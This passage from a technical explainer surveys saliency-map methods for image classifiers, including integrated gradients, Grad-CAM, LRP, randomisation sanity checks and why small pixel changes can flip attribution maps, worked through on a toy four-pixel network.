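At the input (3, 1) with reference (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method that handles saturation and ignores implementation details. Their integrated gradients average the ordinary gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the image $x$, then multiply by the change in each pixel:

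$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-unit example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the patch a score of 1.

The scores always add up to the change in output between baseline and image, a property called completeness:

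$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = S(x) - S(x')$$

For the four-pixel network with a black baseline, every point on the line is a dimmer copy of the image, $(0.50\alpha, 0.51\alpha, 0.50\alpha, 0.50\alpha)$. The left pair stays brighter than the right, so the gradient is (1, 1, 0, 0) throughout. The map is therefore (0.50, 0.51, 0, 0), which sums to 1.01, and the black image scores 0.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and completeness also gives a way to check the error. In the one-unit example, the score is 0.90 instead of 1 with 20 steps, and 0.993 with 300. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5% of the total that completeness requires, and up to 1,000 for a translation network. At the earlier estimate of at most 50 milliseconds per gradient, 300 steps take up to 15 seconds.

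The map depends heavily on the baseline. For the four-pixel example, a mid-grey baseline of 0.5 gives (0, 0.01, 0, 0), and a white one gives (−0.50, −0.49, 0, 0). Both maps are complete, since the grey baseline scores 1 and the white one scores 2. A pixel that equals the baseline always gets zero attribution, so with a black baseline, a dog's black fur gets none. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal of its own. For object recognition they chose black, partly because it can make edges look cleaner.

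Two methods can both satisfy completeness and still divide the total differently. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to $x_1$. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every order of adding the features, assigns 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". They defend the straight line from the baseline to the input as the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

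The four-pixel network has the same ambiguity. Integrated gradients assigns 1.01 to the left pair, but painting that pair black lowers the score by only 0.01, because the right pair then produces almost the same score. Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so the amount assigned to a group of pixels need not match the effect of removing them.

### Grad-CAM and its coarse maps

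Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which records where a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the image:

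$$L = \mathrm{relu}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

Here $A^k$ is the $k$-th grid and $Z$ is the number of cells in it. The method needs one forward pass and only part of a backward pass.

The map is coarse because it is computed from coarse grids. In ResNet, a common image classifier, the last grids have 7 by 7 cells and the image has 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) point out in *CAMERAS* that interpolation supplies 99.9% of the values in the finished map. If the two units of the four-pixel network are treated as two grids of one cell each, Grad-CAM gives a single total of 1.01 and spreads it evenly over all four pixels.

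Averaging the gradients loses further detail, since every cell of a grid gets the same weight. According to Jalwana and colleagues, using each cell's own gradient is worse, because individual gradients react too strongly to small changes in activation. Using an earlier layer gives finer grids, but those layers differ little between classes. Jalwana and colleagues instead enlarge the image in several steps, up to about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and average the resulting activations and gradients. This sharpens the map but requires several passes.

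Guided Grad-CAM adds detail with less computation by multiplying the upsampled Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so its fine lines come entirely from guided backpropagation.

| Method | Passes through the network | Resolution | Map of the four-pixel image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | pixel | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | pixel | (0.50, 0.51, 0, 0) |
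| Guided backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | pixel | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.01 | 1 forward, 1 backward | pixel | (0.25, 0.25, 0.24, 0.24) |
| LRP, $z^+$ rule | 1 forward, 1 backward | pixel | (0.005, 0.005, 0.50, 0.50) |
| DeepLIFT, black reference | 2 forward, 1 backward | pixel | (0.50, 0.51, 0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | usually 20–300 of each | pixel | (0.50, 0.51, 0, 0) |
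| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | cell of the last grid | (1.01, 1.01, 1.01, 1.01) |

### Does the map depend on the network?

A map that explains a network should change when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea. In the first, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down through the whole network, and compared the map with the original at each stage. They also randomised each layer separately while the others kept their learned weights. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network to memorise them with over 95% accuracy, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

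The tests used Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier whose weights were randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps hardly changed as the weights were randomised, and the guided map of a digit still looked plausible when the network had been trained on random labels.

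With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by magnitude stayed similar to the original. But when signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers' weights were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the outline to the multiplication by the input. Multiplying an image by random numbers leaves it recognisable, especially when the background is zero, as it is for handwritten digits.

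They found that the failing maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp transitions without using a network. Even an untrained convolution can produce such a picture. In a network with one small filter, a ReLU and a final sum, a pixel's derivative depends only on which neighbouring ReLUs are active. That pattern is constant throughout a smooth region and changes at an edge.

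The four-pixel network shows how guided backpropagation can be insensitive to a parameter's value. Let the score be $h_1 + b\,h_2$, where $b$ was previously 1. The plain gradient is $(1, 1, b-1, b-1)$, so changing $b$ from −1 to −9 changes the last two values from −2 to −10. Guided backpropagation blocks the signal to $h_2$ whenever $b$ is negative, so it returns (1, 1, −1, −1) in both cases. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed the method theoretically and found that it partly reconstructs the input image, which is consistent with its resemblance to an edge detector.

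Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept the guided maps identical even when early layers changed. In their own run, the guided map still did not change when they randomized the last layer. The method therefore depends on some of the network's parameters, but not on the last layer, which decides the class.

### Why positive-only rules forget the class

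Sixt and colleagues found and explained the same failure in several other methods, including LRP with the $z^+$ rule. This rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which maps every starting vector to the same direction.

Suppose every layer has two units, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other unit in the layer below. Starting with all the relevance on the "cat" unit gives (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) after two and (0.50016, 0.49984) after five. Starting with all of it on the "dog" unit gives (0.49984, 0.50016) after five layers. After scaling for display, the two five-layer maps would look the same.

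This also happens in real networks. Sixt and colleagues computed $z^+$ maps of one photograph for VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights, first for the class "Persian cat" and then for "King Charles Spaniel". The two maps were almost identical. They also started the backward pass from different random vectors and measured the cosine similarity between the results as the pass moved toward the input (1 means the same direction). All the modified methods they tested reached at least 0.99, except DeepLIFT and the form of LRP that matches gradient times input. DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because its rule lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

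How LRP should be judged therefore depends on which rule it uses. A popular compromise applies the signed rule in the top layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Its maps change under randomisation, but Sixt and colleagues found that on VGG-16 mostly the local brightness changed, while the fine structure stayed the same.

They suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because the usual datasets show one kind of object per image, so nobody compared saliency maps for two classes on the same image. They also acknowledge that insensitivity to the later layers may be harmless in some uses, such as when local features of a brain scan are enough to predict a disease.

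### What the randomisation tests leave open

Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the data as well as the method. If an image contains a single object on a plain background, maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight the object, so their similarity is little evidence against the method. They built images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps then highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed this version of the test, and Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in such tests to prefer either.

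That result doesn't quite show that guided backpropagation depends on the late layers. Training a network for a different task changes its early layers as well as its late ones, so a map can change even if it doesn't depend on the late layers. The result is compatible with the finding of Sixt and colleagues that, within one network, the guided map barely depends on the class.

A second objection, which Binder and colleagues also raised, is that the result depends on the similarity measure. Integrated gradients look insensitive to the weights when compared by magnitude, but very sensitive when compared by signed value. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and reported a rank correlation near zero for integrated gradients as soon as the last layer was random. Sixt and colleagues worried instead about overstating the change,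 since a random last layer sometimes only flipped the sign of a $z^+$ map, so they also compared the inverted map to avoid counting a flip as a real change.

Passing the randomisation tests also proves little, because a program that drew fresh random noise for every network would produce very different maps before and after randomisation, and so would pass. The tests can rule out a map for a task that depends on the weights, but they can't rank the methods that pass.

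*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the failures differently. It argues that methods like guided backpropagation depict the input information used in the decision, and that it is a mistake to read their maps as scores for each pixel. This might explain why such maps have helped people find spurious correlations despite failing the tests, but it does not make their values usable as importance scores.

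### What completeness cannot deliver

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that completeness guarantees nothing for some common questions, although many users treat integrated gradients as safer than the plain gradient because it is complete. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a method that builds on Shapley values. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

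The questions concern how the output behaves when one feature changes near the given input. Would raising it raise the score? Does the score react to it at all? A user looks at the feature's score and decides. Specificity is the worst-case chance of accepting the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity (in the statistical sense) is the worst-case chance of rejecting it when it is false. The theorem states that

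$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves equality, so no way of reading the map can beat guessing across all the models considered.

The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to allow one behaviour near the input and another further away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

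An example with a single feature shows why. The baseline is 0 and the input is 0.5. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises from 0 at the baseline to 0.6 at $x = 0.4$, then falls with slope −1 to 0.5 at the input. Completeness requires an attribution of 0.5 for both models, because each output changes by 0.5 between the baseline and the input. But slightly brightening the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. The plain gradient at the input gives the correct direction for both, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B.

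A positive score therefore does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a zero score does not imply that the output ignores the feature, although maps are commonly read this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's result.

The theorem covers the worst case, so attribution methods might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight datasets, training ten networks on each and changing single features by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. On simple tabular data, the plain gradient and other local methods could do better. On images, every method, including the plain gradient, did about as well as guessing. The experiment treated single pixels as features,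 which is a hard test, but most people also read saliency maps pixel by pixel.

Attribution scores are still informative when the model is linear. The plain gradient, where it exists, correctly describes the effect of a small enough change to the input. Complete methods still divide the difference between the model's output and its baseline output among the input features, which is useful if that is what the user wants to know. For any other question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating it exactly and then running the model many times on suitably changed inputs.

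Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, summarise the theorem as saying that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That overstates it, since the theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to that description. It argues that when features are correlated and equally good models rely on different ones, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" presumably means that the ranking orders every pair. Its detailed cases are decision trees and linear models, but neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated.

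### What speaks for each variant

The choice of method matters because different methods produce different maps. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, VGG-16 labels a photograph of a dog behind a book "greyhound". The plain gradient highlights the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book.

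The plain gradient is the right choice for measuring the effect of small input changes, and it passes the randomisation tests. Gradient times input adds only one multiplication and is worth using if zero means "absent" in the network's input, but it gives saturated features scores near zero.

Integrated gradients are suited to explaining the total difference between a network's output for an input and its output for a meaningful baseline. They have also helped find faults in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied them to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active, and noticed that several atoms with different neighbours received identical scores. This happened because the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. DeepLIFT handles saturation with a small fraction of the computation and also reacts to randomised weights, so it is a sensible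 substitute when computing hundreds of gradients is impractical. However, rewriting the network without changing its function can change DeepLIFT's map.

LRP with a signed rule is defensible, although on plain ReLU networks it adds little to gradient times input. Positive-only rules are hard to defend when the goal is to explain why the network chose a particular class. Grad-CAM is better for that purpose, provided a region the size of a grid cell is precise enough. Guided backpropagation produces the sharpest maps but is the hardest to justify, because its maps may look convincing only because they show the edges in the image.

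## Why small changes to the pixels alter the map

In the four-pixel image (0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50), darkening each left pixel and brightening each right pixel by 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, gives (0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.51). The left pair now sums to 0.99 and the right pair to 1.02, so the input to $h_1$ falls to −0.03, its ReLU outputs zero, and the whole score comes from $h_2$.

| | Original image | Changed image |
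|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Plain gradient | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (0.50, 0.51, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.51, 0.51) |
| LRP, $z^+$ rule | (0.005, 0.005, 0.50, 0.50) | (0, 0, 0.51, 0.51) |
| Grad-CAM | (1.01, 1.01, 1.01, 1.01) | (1.02, 1.02, 1.02, 1.02) |

The score rises by 1%, and the plain gradient moves entirely from one pair of pixels to the other. The top-2 overlap of the two maps (the share of their two highest-scored pixels in common) is zero. The predicted class stays the same against a rival class that always scores 1.

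Moving all four pixels by $\delta$ changes the gap between the two sums by $4\delta$, so any change above 0.0025 per pixel, which is less than one grey level, reverses a gap of 0.01. Even a change of 0.01 per pixel is therefore larger than necessary. The running limit of 8 grey levels per pixel could reverse a gap of up to about 0.125.

Integrated gradients average over a whole line of images, but this doesn't protect the map here because the same pair leads all the way from black to the image. In any ReLU network without added constants, a map that integrates from black has all the jumps of the plain gradient. With a baseline of (0.10, 0.10, 0, 0) instead, the lead switches from one pair to the other 87% of the way along the line to the changed image, and the map moves only from (0.40, 0.41, 0, 0) to (0.34, 0.35, 0.07, 0.07).

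The $z^+$ map and Grad-CAM hardly change, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, since the $z^+$ map already gave more weight to the wrong pair and Grad-CAM doesn't distinguish between the pairs.

### Constant gradients with jumps between them

The flip is abrupt because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. For a given set of active units, only weighted sums remain, and these combine into a single weighted sum of the pixels. *GraN-GAN* (2021), a paper on networks that generate images, gives the general form:

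$$S(x) = w_k^\top x + b_k \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in region } k$$

The gradient is $w_k$ throughout the region. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) calls the record of which units are active an "activation pattern", and the set of inputs that share one pattern a "linear region". Derivatives are provably stable within a region. For images whose right pair isn't completely black, the four-pixel network has two regions, one where the left pair leads and one where the right pair leads.

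As an image changes gradually, its plain gradient map stays exactly the same until a unit switches on or off, and then the map jumps. When $h_1$ switches off, the map loses that unit's weights, (1, 1, −1, −1), which turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1, 1). The jump is the same size however far the image has crossed the boundary.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* that the number of regions can grow exponentially with a network's depth, though only polynomially with its width. As the number of regions grows, so does the number of discontinuities in the gradient. The four-pixel network exaggerates the effect of crossing a single boundary, because half of its units switch at once. In a large network, one unit usually contributes little to the map, so a big change requires either many units to switch or a few influential ones.

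Piecewise linearity also affects how a map relates to the decision. According to *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021), the gradient in a ReLU network may be perpendicular to the nearest piece of the decision boundary, or only to the extension of some other piece. The image (0.65, 0.65, 0.60, 0.60) is an example of the second case. Its score is 1.30 and the rival's is 1. Its map, (1, 1, 0, 0), suggests that darkening the left pair by a total of 0.30 would make the two scores equal. But the score stops falling at 1.20, where the right pair starts to determine it, so darkening the left pair alone would never bring the image to the boundary.

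### Many small changes in one direction

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility of maps with the Hessian, the matrix $H$ of second derivatives. Its entry $H_{ij}$ gives the rate at which pixel $i$'s derivative changes as pixel $j$ changes. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

For a weighted sum, $H$ is zero and no perturbation can alter the map. $H$ is also zero inside a linear region of a ReLU network, so the formula does not capture the jumps in the gradient between regions. The formula applies to networks with smooth units such as softplus, $\log(1 + e^u)$, which resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner and has a slope that rises gradually from 0 to 1.

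The simplest model that isn't linear passes one weighted sum through a curved function, $S = g(w^\top x)$. The gradient is $w\,g'(w^\top x)$, and its first-order change is $w\,(w^\top \delta)\,g''(w^\top x)$. Dividing the change by the gradient gives the relative change in each pixel's derivative:

$$\frac{(w^\top \delta)\, g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

If an attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^\top\delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the Euclidean length of $w$ stays fixed, since preprocessing and the usual training penalty on large weights keep it from growing with image size. The sum of the absolute weights can still grow. If $d$ weights have equal size and $w$ has Euclidean length 1, each weight has size $1/\sqrt{d}$ and their absolute values sum to $\sqrt{d}$. The table shows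 $w^\top\delta$ for a change of 8/255 per value.

| Input | Values | Coordinated signs | Random signs (typical size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 3 by 3 colour filter | 27 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 32 by 32 colour image | 3,072 | 1.7 | 0.03 |
| 224 by 224 colour image | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.03 |

Goodfellow and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain why prediction attacks work, because coordinated changes add up while random ones mostly cancel. The first row shows that the effect depends on how many input values carry appreciable weight in a unit, so the output of a unit that covers a small patch is much harder to change than that of one that covers the whole image.

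The model has two limitations. First, a value of 12.2 lies far outside the range in which a first-order estimate holds. For a softplus unit with an input of 0, the formula predicts that the gradient will grow by about 600%, but the slope can only rise from 0.5 to 1, which is 100%. Second, a single unit of this kind cannot rearrange a map. The relative change is the same for every pixel, so the whole map gets brighter or dimmer and looks identical once its values are rescaled to sum to 1, as Ghorbani and colleagues do.

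With just two softplus units, a small change to the pixels can alter the map while leaving the score the same. One unit reads the left half of a 224 by 224 colour image and the other reads the right half. Each unit has equal-sized weights that form a vector of length 1, and the score is the sum of the two outputs. If an image gives both units an input of 0, both slopes are 0.5 and the two halves of the map are equally bright. Raising the left unit's input to 0.93 and lowering the right unit's to −2 changes the slopes to 0.72 and 0.12. The left half of the map is then six times as bright as the right, but the score is still 1.39. This requires changing each pixel value by about 0.9 grey levels on the left and 1.9 on the right. In a 32 by 32 image, the right half would need a change of about 13 levels, well over the limit of 8.

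In experiments on real networks, Ghorbani and colleagues found that maps of CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 by 32 pixels, were more robust than maps of ImageNet photographs, and they took this as support for the dimension argument. But the comparison is confounded because they used different networks for the two datasets and counted the top 100 pixels on CIFAR-10 but the top 1,000 on ImageNet. Those are about 10% and 2% of the pixels, respectively, and larger shares overlap more by chance.

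### Why the prediction can stay the same

In the one-unit model, the perturbation that changes the gradient most is also the one that changes the score most, so a map attack would disturb the prediction as well. With several units, the two separate. Ghorbani and colleagues worked this out for a network with one hidden layer,

$$S = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j^\top x)$$

in which the weight vectors $w_j$ are at right angles to one another. The score changes fastest along the gradient, which mixes the weight vectors of all units with non-zero slopes. The gradient itself changes fastest along the single $w_j$ for which $|v_j\, g''(w_j^\top x)|\,\|w_j\|^2$ is largest. A unit in the middle of its bend has a large second derivative and can therefore dominate the change in the map, even if it contributes little to the score.

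They also measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a network they had converted to softplus and retrained, and concluded that fragility of the map can be orthogonal to fragility of the prediction. With 3,072 values per image, two random directions are typically within about one degree of perpendicular, so a right angle is less remarkable than it sounds. The result suggests that the two directions are largely unrelated, which is enough for a map attack to work.

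To first order, keeping a class score $S$ constant imposes one linear condition on the perturbation $\delta$: $\nabla S \cdot \delta = 0$. Keeping all 1,000 ImageNet scores constant imposes at most 1,000 conditions on 150,528 pixel values, which leaves at least 149,528 independent directions in which to look for a different map. Keeping only the predicted class is easier, because the scores can change as long as the same one stays highest.

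A ReLU network's scores are continuous, so a small step can change a score by at most the length of the step times the steepest slope along the way. No such limit applies to changes in the gradient. In the four-pixel network, the image (0.495, 0.505, 0.505, 0.505) has the same score as the original, exactly 1.01, but its map is (0, 0, 1, 1).

That network has only two maps, while a deep network can have a different one for each of its regions. This helps explain how an attacker could produce arbitrary maps with a negligible change in the prediction, a stronger claim that Sarpong and Commey describe as well documented.

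### How sharply the surface of equal output bends

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) describes the same behaviour geometrically. All images with the same score form a surface. If images had only two pixels, this surface would be a contour line, like those on a hiking map, and the gradient would point straight uphill, at right angles to the line. Someone walking along the contour stays at the same height, but the uphill direction turns as the line bends. Similarly, an attacker who keeps the score constant can turn the gradient only as fast as the surface bends.

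Curvature measures how sharply a contour bends. The gradient is at right angles to the contour, so if the contour follows a circle of radius $r$, the gradient turns by $1/r$ radians for each unit of distance along it. A step of 0.0157 turns the gradient by less than one degree if the radius is 1, but by 90 degrees if the radius is 0.01. A surface in $d$ dimensions has $d - 1$ principal curvatures, and the largest in absolute value, $\lambda_{\max}$, limits how fast the gradient can turn in any direction along the surface.

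The theorem that makes this precise concerns the normalised gradient $n = \nabla S/\|\nabla S\|$, which has length 1 and keeps only the relative importance of the pixels. It assumes a network whose units are all softplus units with a sharpness parameter $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta u}\right)$$

Take an image $p$ and the part of its surface of equal output that lies within a small distance of it. This part must be connected, and the gradient's length must stay above some positive number $c$ everywhere on it. Then for every other image $p_0$ on that part,

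$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $d_g$ is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest route from $p$ to $p_0$ along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights.

The proof first bounds the size of the Hessian by $\beta$ times a constant computed from the weights, then divides by the length of the gradient to get a limit on curvature. This division explains the condition on $c$, because where the gradient is nearly zero, even a tiny change can greatly alter its direction.

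The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharply a softplus unit bends. The second derivative of softplus peaks at $\beta/4$, so with a larger $\beta$ the slope changes over a narrower range of inputs, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity the function approaches the ReLU. The table shows the plain gradient of the four-pixel network with softplus units in place of its ReLUs.

| $\beta$ | Original image | Changed image |
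|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.52, 0.52, 0.48, 0.48) | (0.43, 0.43, 0.57, 0.57) |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.73, 0.27, 0.27) | (0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95) |
| 1,000 | (1.00, 1.00, 0.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 0.00, 1.00, 1.00) |

At $\beta = 10$ the map also shows that the two pairs are almost equally bright, which the ReLU map does not show. The bound grows with $\beta$ and becomes infinite for a ReLU network, because the network's surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature diverges. A later section covers softplus as a remedy.

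Dombrowski and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that two nearly identical images may be far apart along the surface, which is the distance that matters for the map. On a strongly curved surface, this geodesic distance can be much greater than the straight-line distance. The difference contributes little to the change in the four-pixel network's map, almost all of which comes from the kink. The original image and (0.495, 0.505, 0.505, 0.505) are 0.010 apart in a straight line and 0.014 apart along the surface, which runs up to the kink and down the other side.

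The theorem is better evidence about which factors matter than about how much any particular map can change. The constant $C$ contains products of the norms of all the layers' weights, and such products grow quickly. With 16 layers whose weights each have a norm of 2, and with $c$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, $C$ is about 8.6 billion. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the bound is informative only for distances below about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. Ghorbani and colleagues derived a similar product of weight norms and warned that bounds of this type are rarely tight in practice. A large bound also leaves open whether a map is fragile.

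### Gradients that resemble noise

The curvature bound doesn't measure how often the kinks occur in a deep network. Balduzzi and colleagues examined this in a network with random weights, one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in every hidden layer. They computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs, much like stepping a single pixel through its 256 grey levels.

In a network with one hidden layer, the derivative is a sum over the active units, and each step in the input switches only a few of them on or off. Derivatives at neighbouring inputs therefore stay close together, like successive positions in a random walk. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. Balduzzi and colleagues call such gradients "shattered".

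They also calculated how fast the resemblance between the gradients at two inputs falls with depth. A deep network's gradient is a sum over all the paths from input to output, and a path counts only if every unit along it is active. If half of the units in each layer are active for any one input, and a quarter are active for both inputs, then half of the units active for the first input are also active for the second. A path through $L$ layers that is active for the first input is therefore active for the second with probability $1/2^L$. The correlation between the two gradients is also $1/2^L$, which is about 0.001 for 10 layers.

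Residual networks, or resnets, have skip connections that add a block's input to its output, and their gradients shatter far more slowly with depth. With batch normalisation, the correlation falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a 100-layer resnet, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 if the network scales each block's contribution down to a tenth, and 0.1 if it doesn't. Balduzzi and colleagues also found that, on CIFAR-10 images, the gradients of 50-layer networks kept more of their structure with skip connections. Still, Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated the maps of an 18-layer resnet about as well as those of VGG-16.

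The shattering result concerns noise in a derivative as the input changes. It does not explain why saliency maps look grainy, because graininess is a difference between neighbouring pixels of one map. The analysis also covers only networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training.

The assumption about active units also does not hold for an image and a slightly perturbed copy, because the two share nearly all of them. The path argument still gives a rough estimate. If 99% of each layer's active units stay active, the correlation after 50 layers is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.6. If 95% stay active, it is about 0.08. The gradient of a deep network can therefore change a lot even when few units switch in each layer, at least if the network is untrained.

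Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that the training data do not determine a model's gradient in directions in which the data do not vary.

### Checkerboards from pooling and striding

The graininess of a single map comes from the gradient itself. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, split saliency maps into spatial frequencies, where low frequencies make up broad patches and high frequencies make up detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Averaged over 1,000 images, maps from gradient methods had more power at high frequencies than maps from perturbation-based methods, and the excess was already present in the gradient.

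Max-pooling produces much of the scatter of isolated points in a saliency map, because its backward rule sends each window's whole derivative to a single position. Average-pooling would give each position in a 2 by 2 window a quarter of the derivative.

A stride has a similar effect. A filter three pixels wide with a stride of 2 moves two pixels at a time, so it covers every other pixel twice and the rest once. If all of its weights and all the derivatives from the layer above are 1, the derivatives at the pixels alternate between 1 and 2. This alternation comes entirely from the filter's spacing, not from the image.

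Muzellec and colleagues checked that the architecture was responsible for the high frequencies. In a 50-layer ResNet, they increased at each max-pooling step on the way back to the image, and an untrained copy of the network showed a similar pattern. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly reduced the high frequencies. In VGG-16, max-pooling with a stride of 1 introduced less high-frequency content than a stride of 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little further difference.

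The same operation makes the fine detail unstable. If two neighbours in a pooling window have values 0.500 and 0.501, a change of less than one grey level can reverse which is larger, and the derivative then moves from one to the other. The four-pixel network behaves the same way because its score is the larger of two sums.

Muzellec and colleagues propose a repair called FORGrad, which removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before the saliency method uses it. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and method using 1,280 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,280 others. Their faithfulness score compares the results of two procedures. Adding pixels to a blank image in order of importance should raise the class probability quickly, and deleting them from the real image in the same order should lower it quickly. Their stability score is the distance between an image's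 map and the map of a copy with random noise added, so lower is better.

| Method (50-layer resnet) | Faithfulness | with filter | Stability score | with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

For the plain gradient, this is a large gain for almost no extra computing: 100 maps took 0.89 seconds instead of 0.78. The improvement in stability is perhaps more telling, because the cut-off maximised faithfulness, not stability. Integrated gradients, however, became slightly less stable, and the filter made less difference to a vision transformer, an architecture without max-pooling. The faithfulness score also has limits, since guided backpropagation scores higher than the filtered plain gradient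 even though guided maps barely depend on the class.

Muzellec and colleagues treat the high frequencies as noise, mainly because the filtered gradient predicts the change in the network's output nearly as well as the full one does. This can't hold for every perturbation. Suppose four pixels have derivatives 1, 2, 1 and 2, and a strong filter replaces each with 1.5. If the pixels change by −0.01, +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, the full gradient correctly predicts a rise of 0.02, and the filtered one predicts no change. The checkerboard pattern in the gradient is a real sensitivity of the network, and an attacker can use it. Filtering it out is reasonable when the goal is to find which part of the picture matters, but not when the goal is to study how the network responds to fine perturbations. The stability score doesn't show whether the high frequencies matter in an attack either, because it uses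 random noise.

### What a coarser map gains and loses

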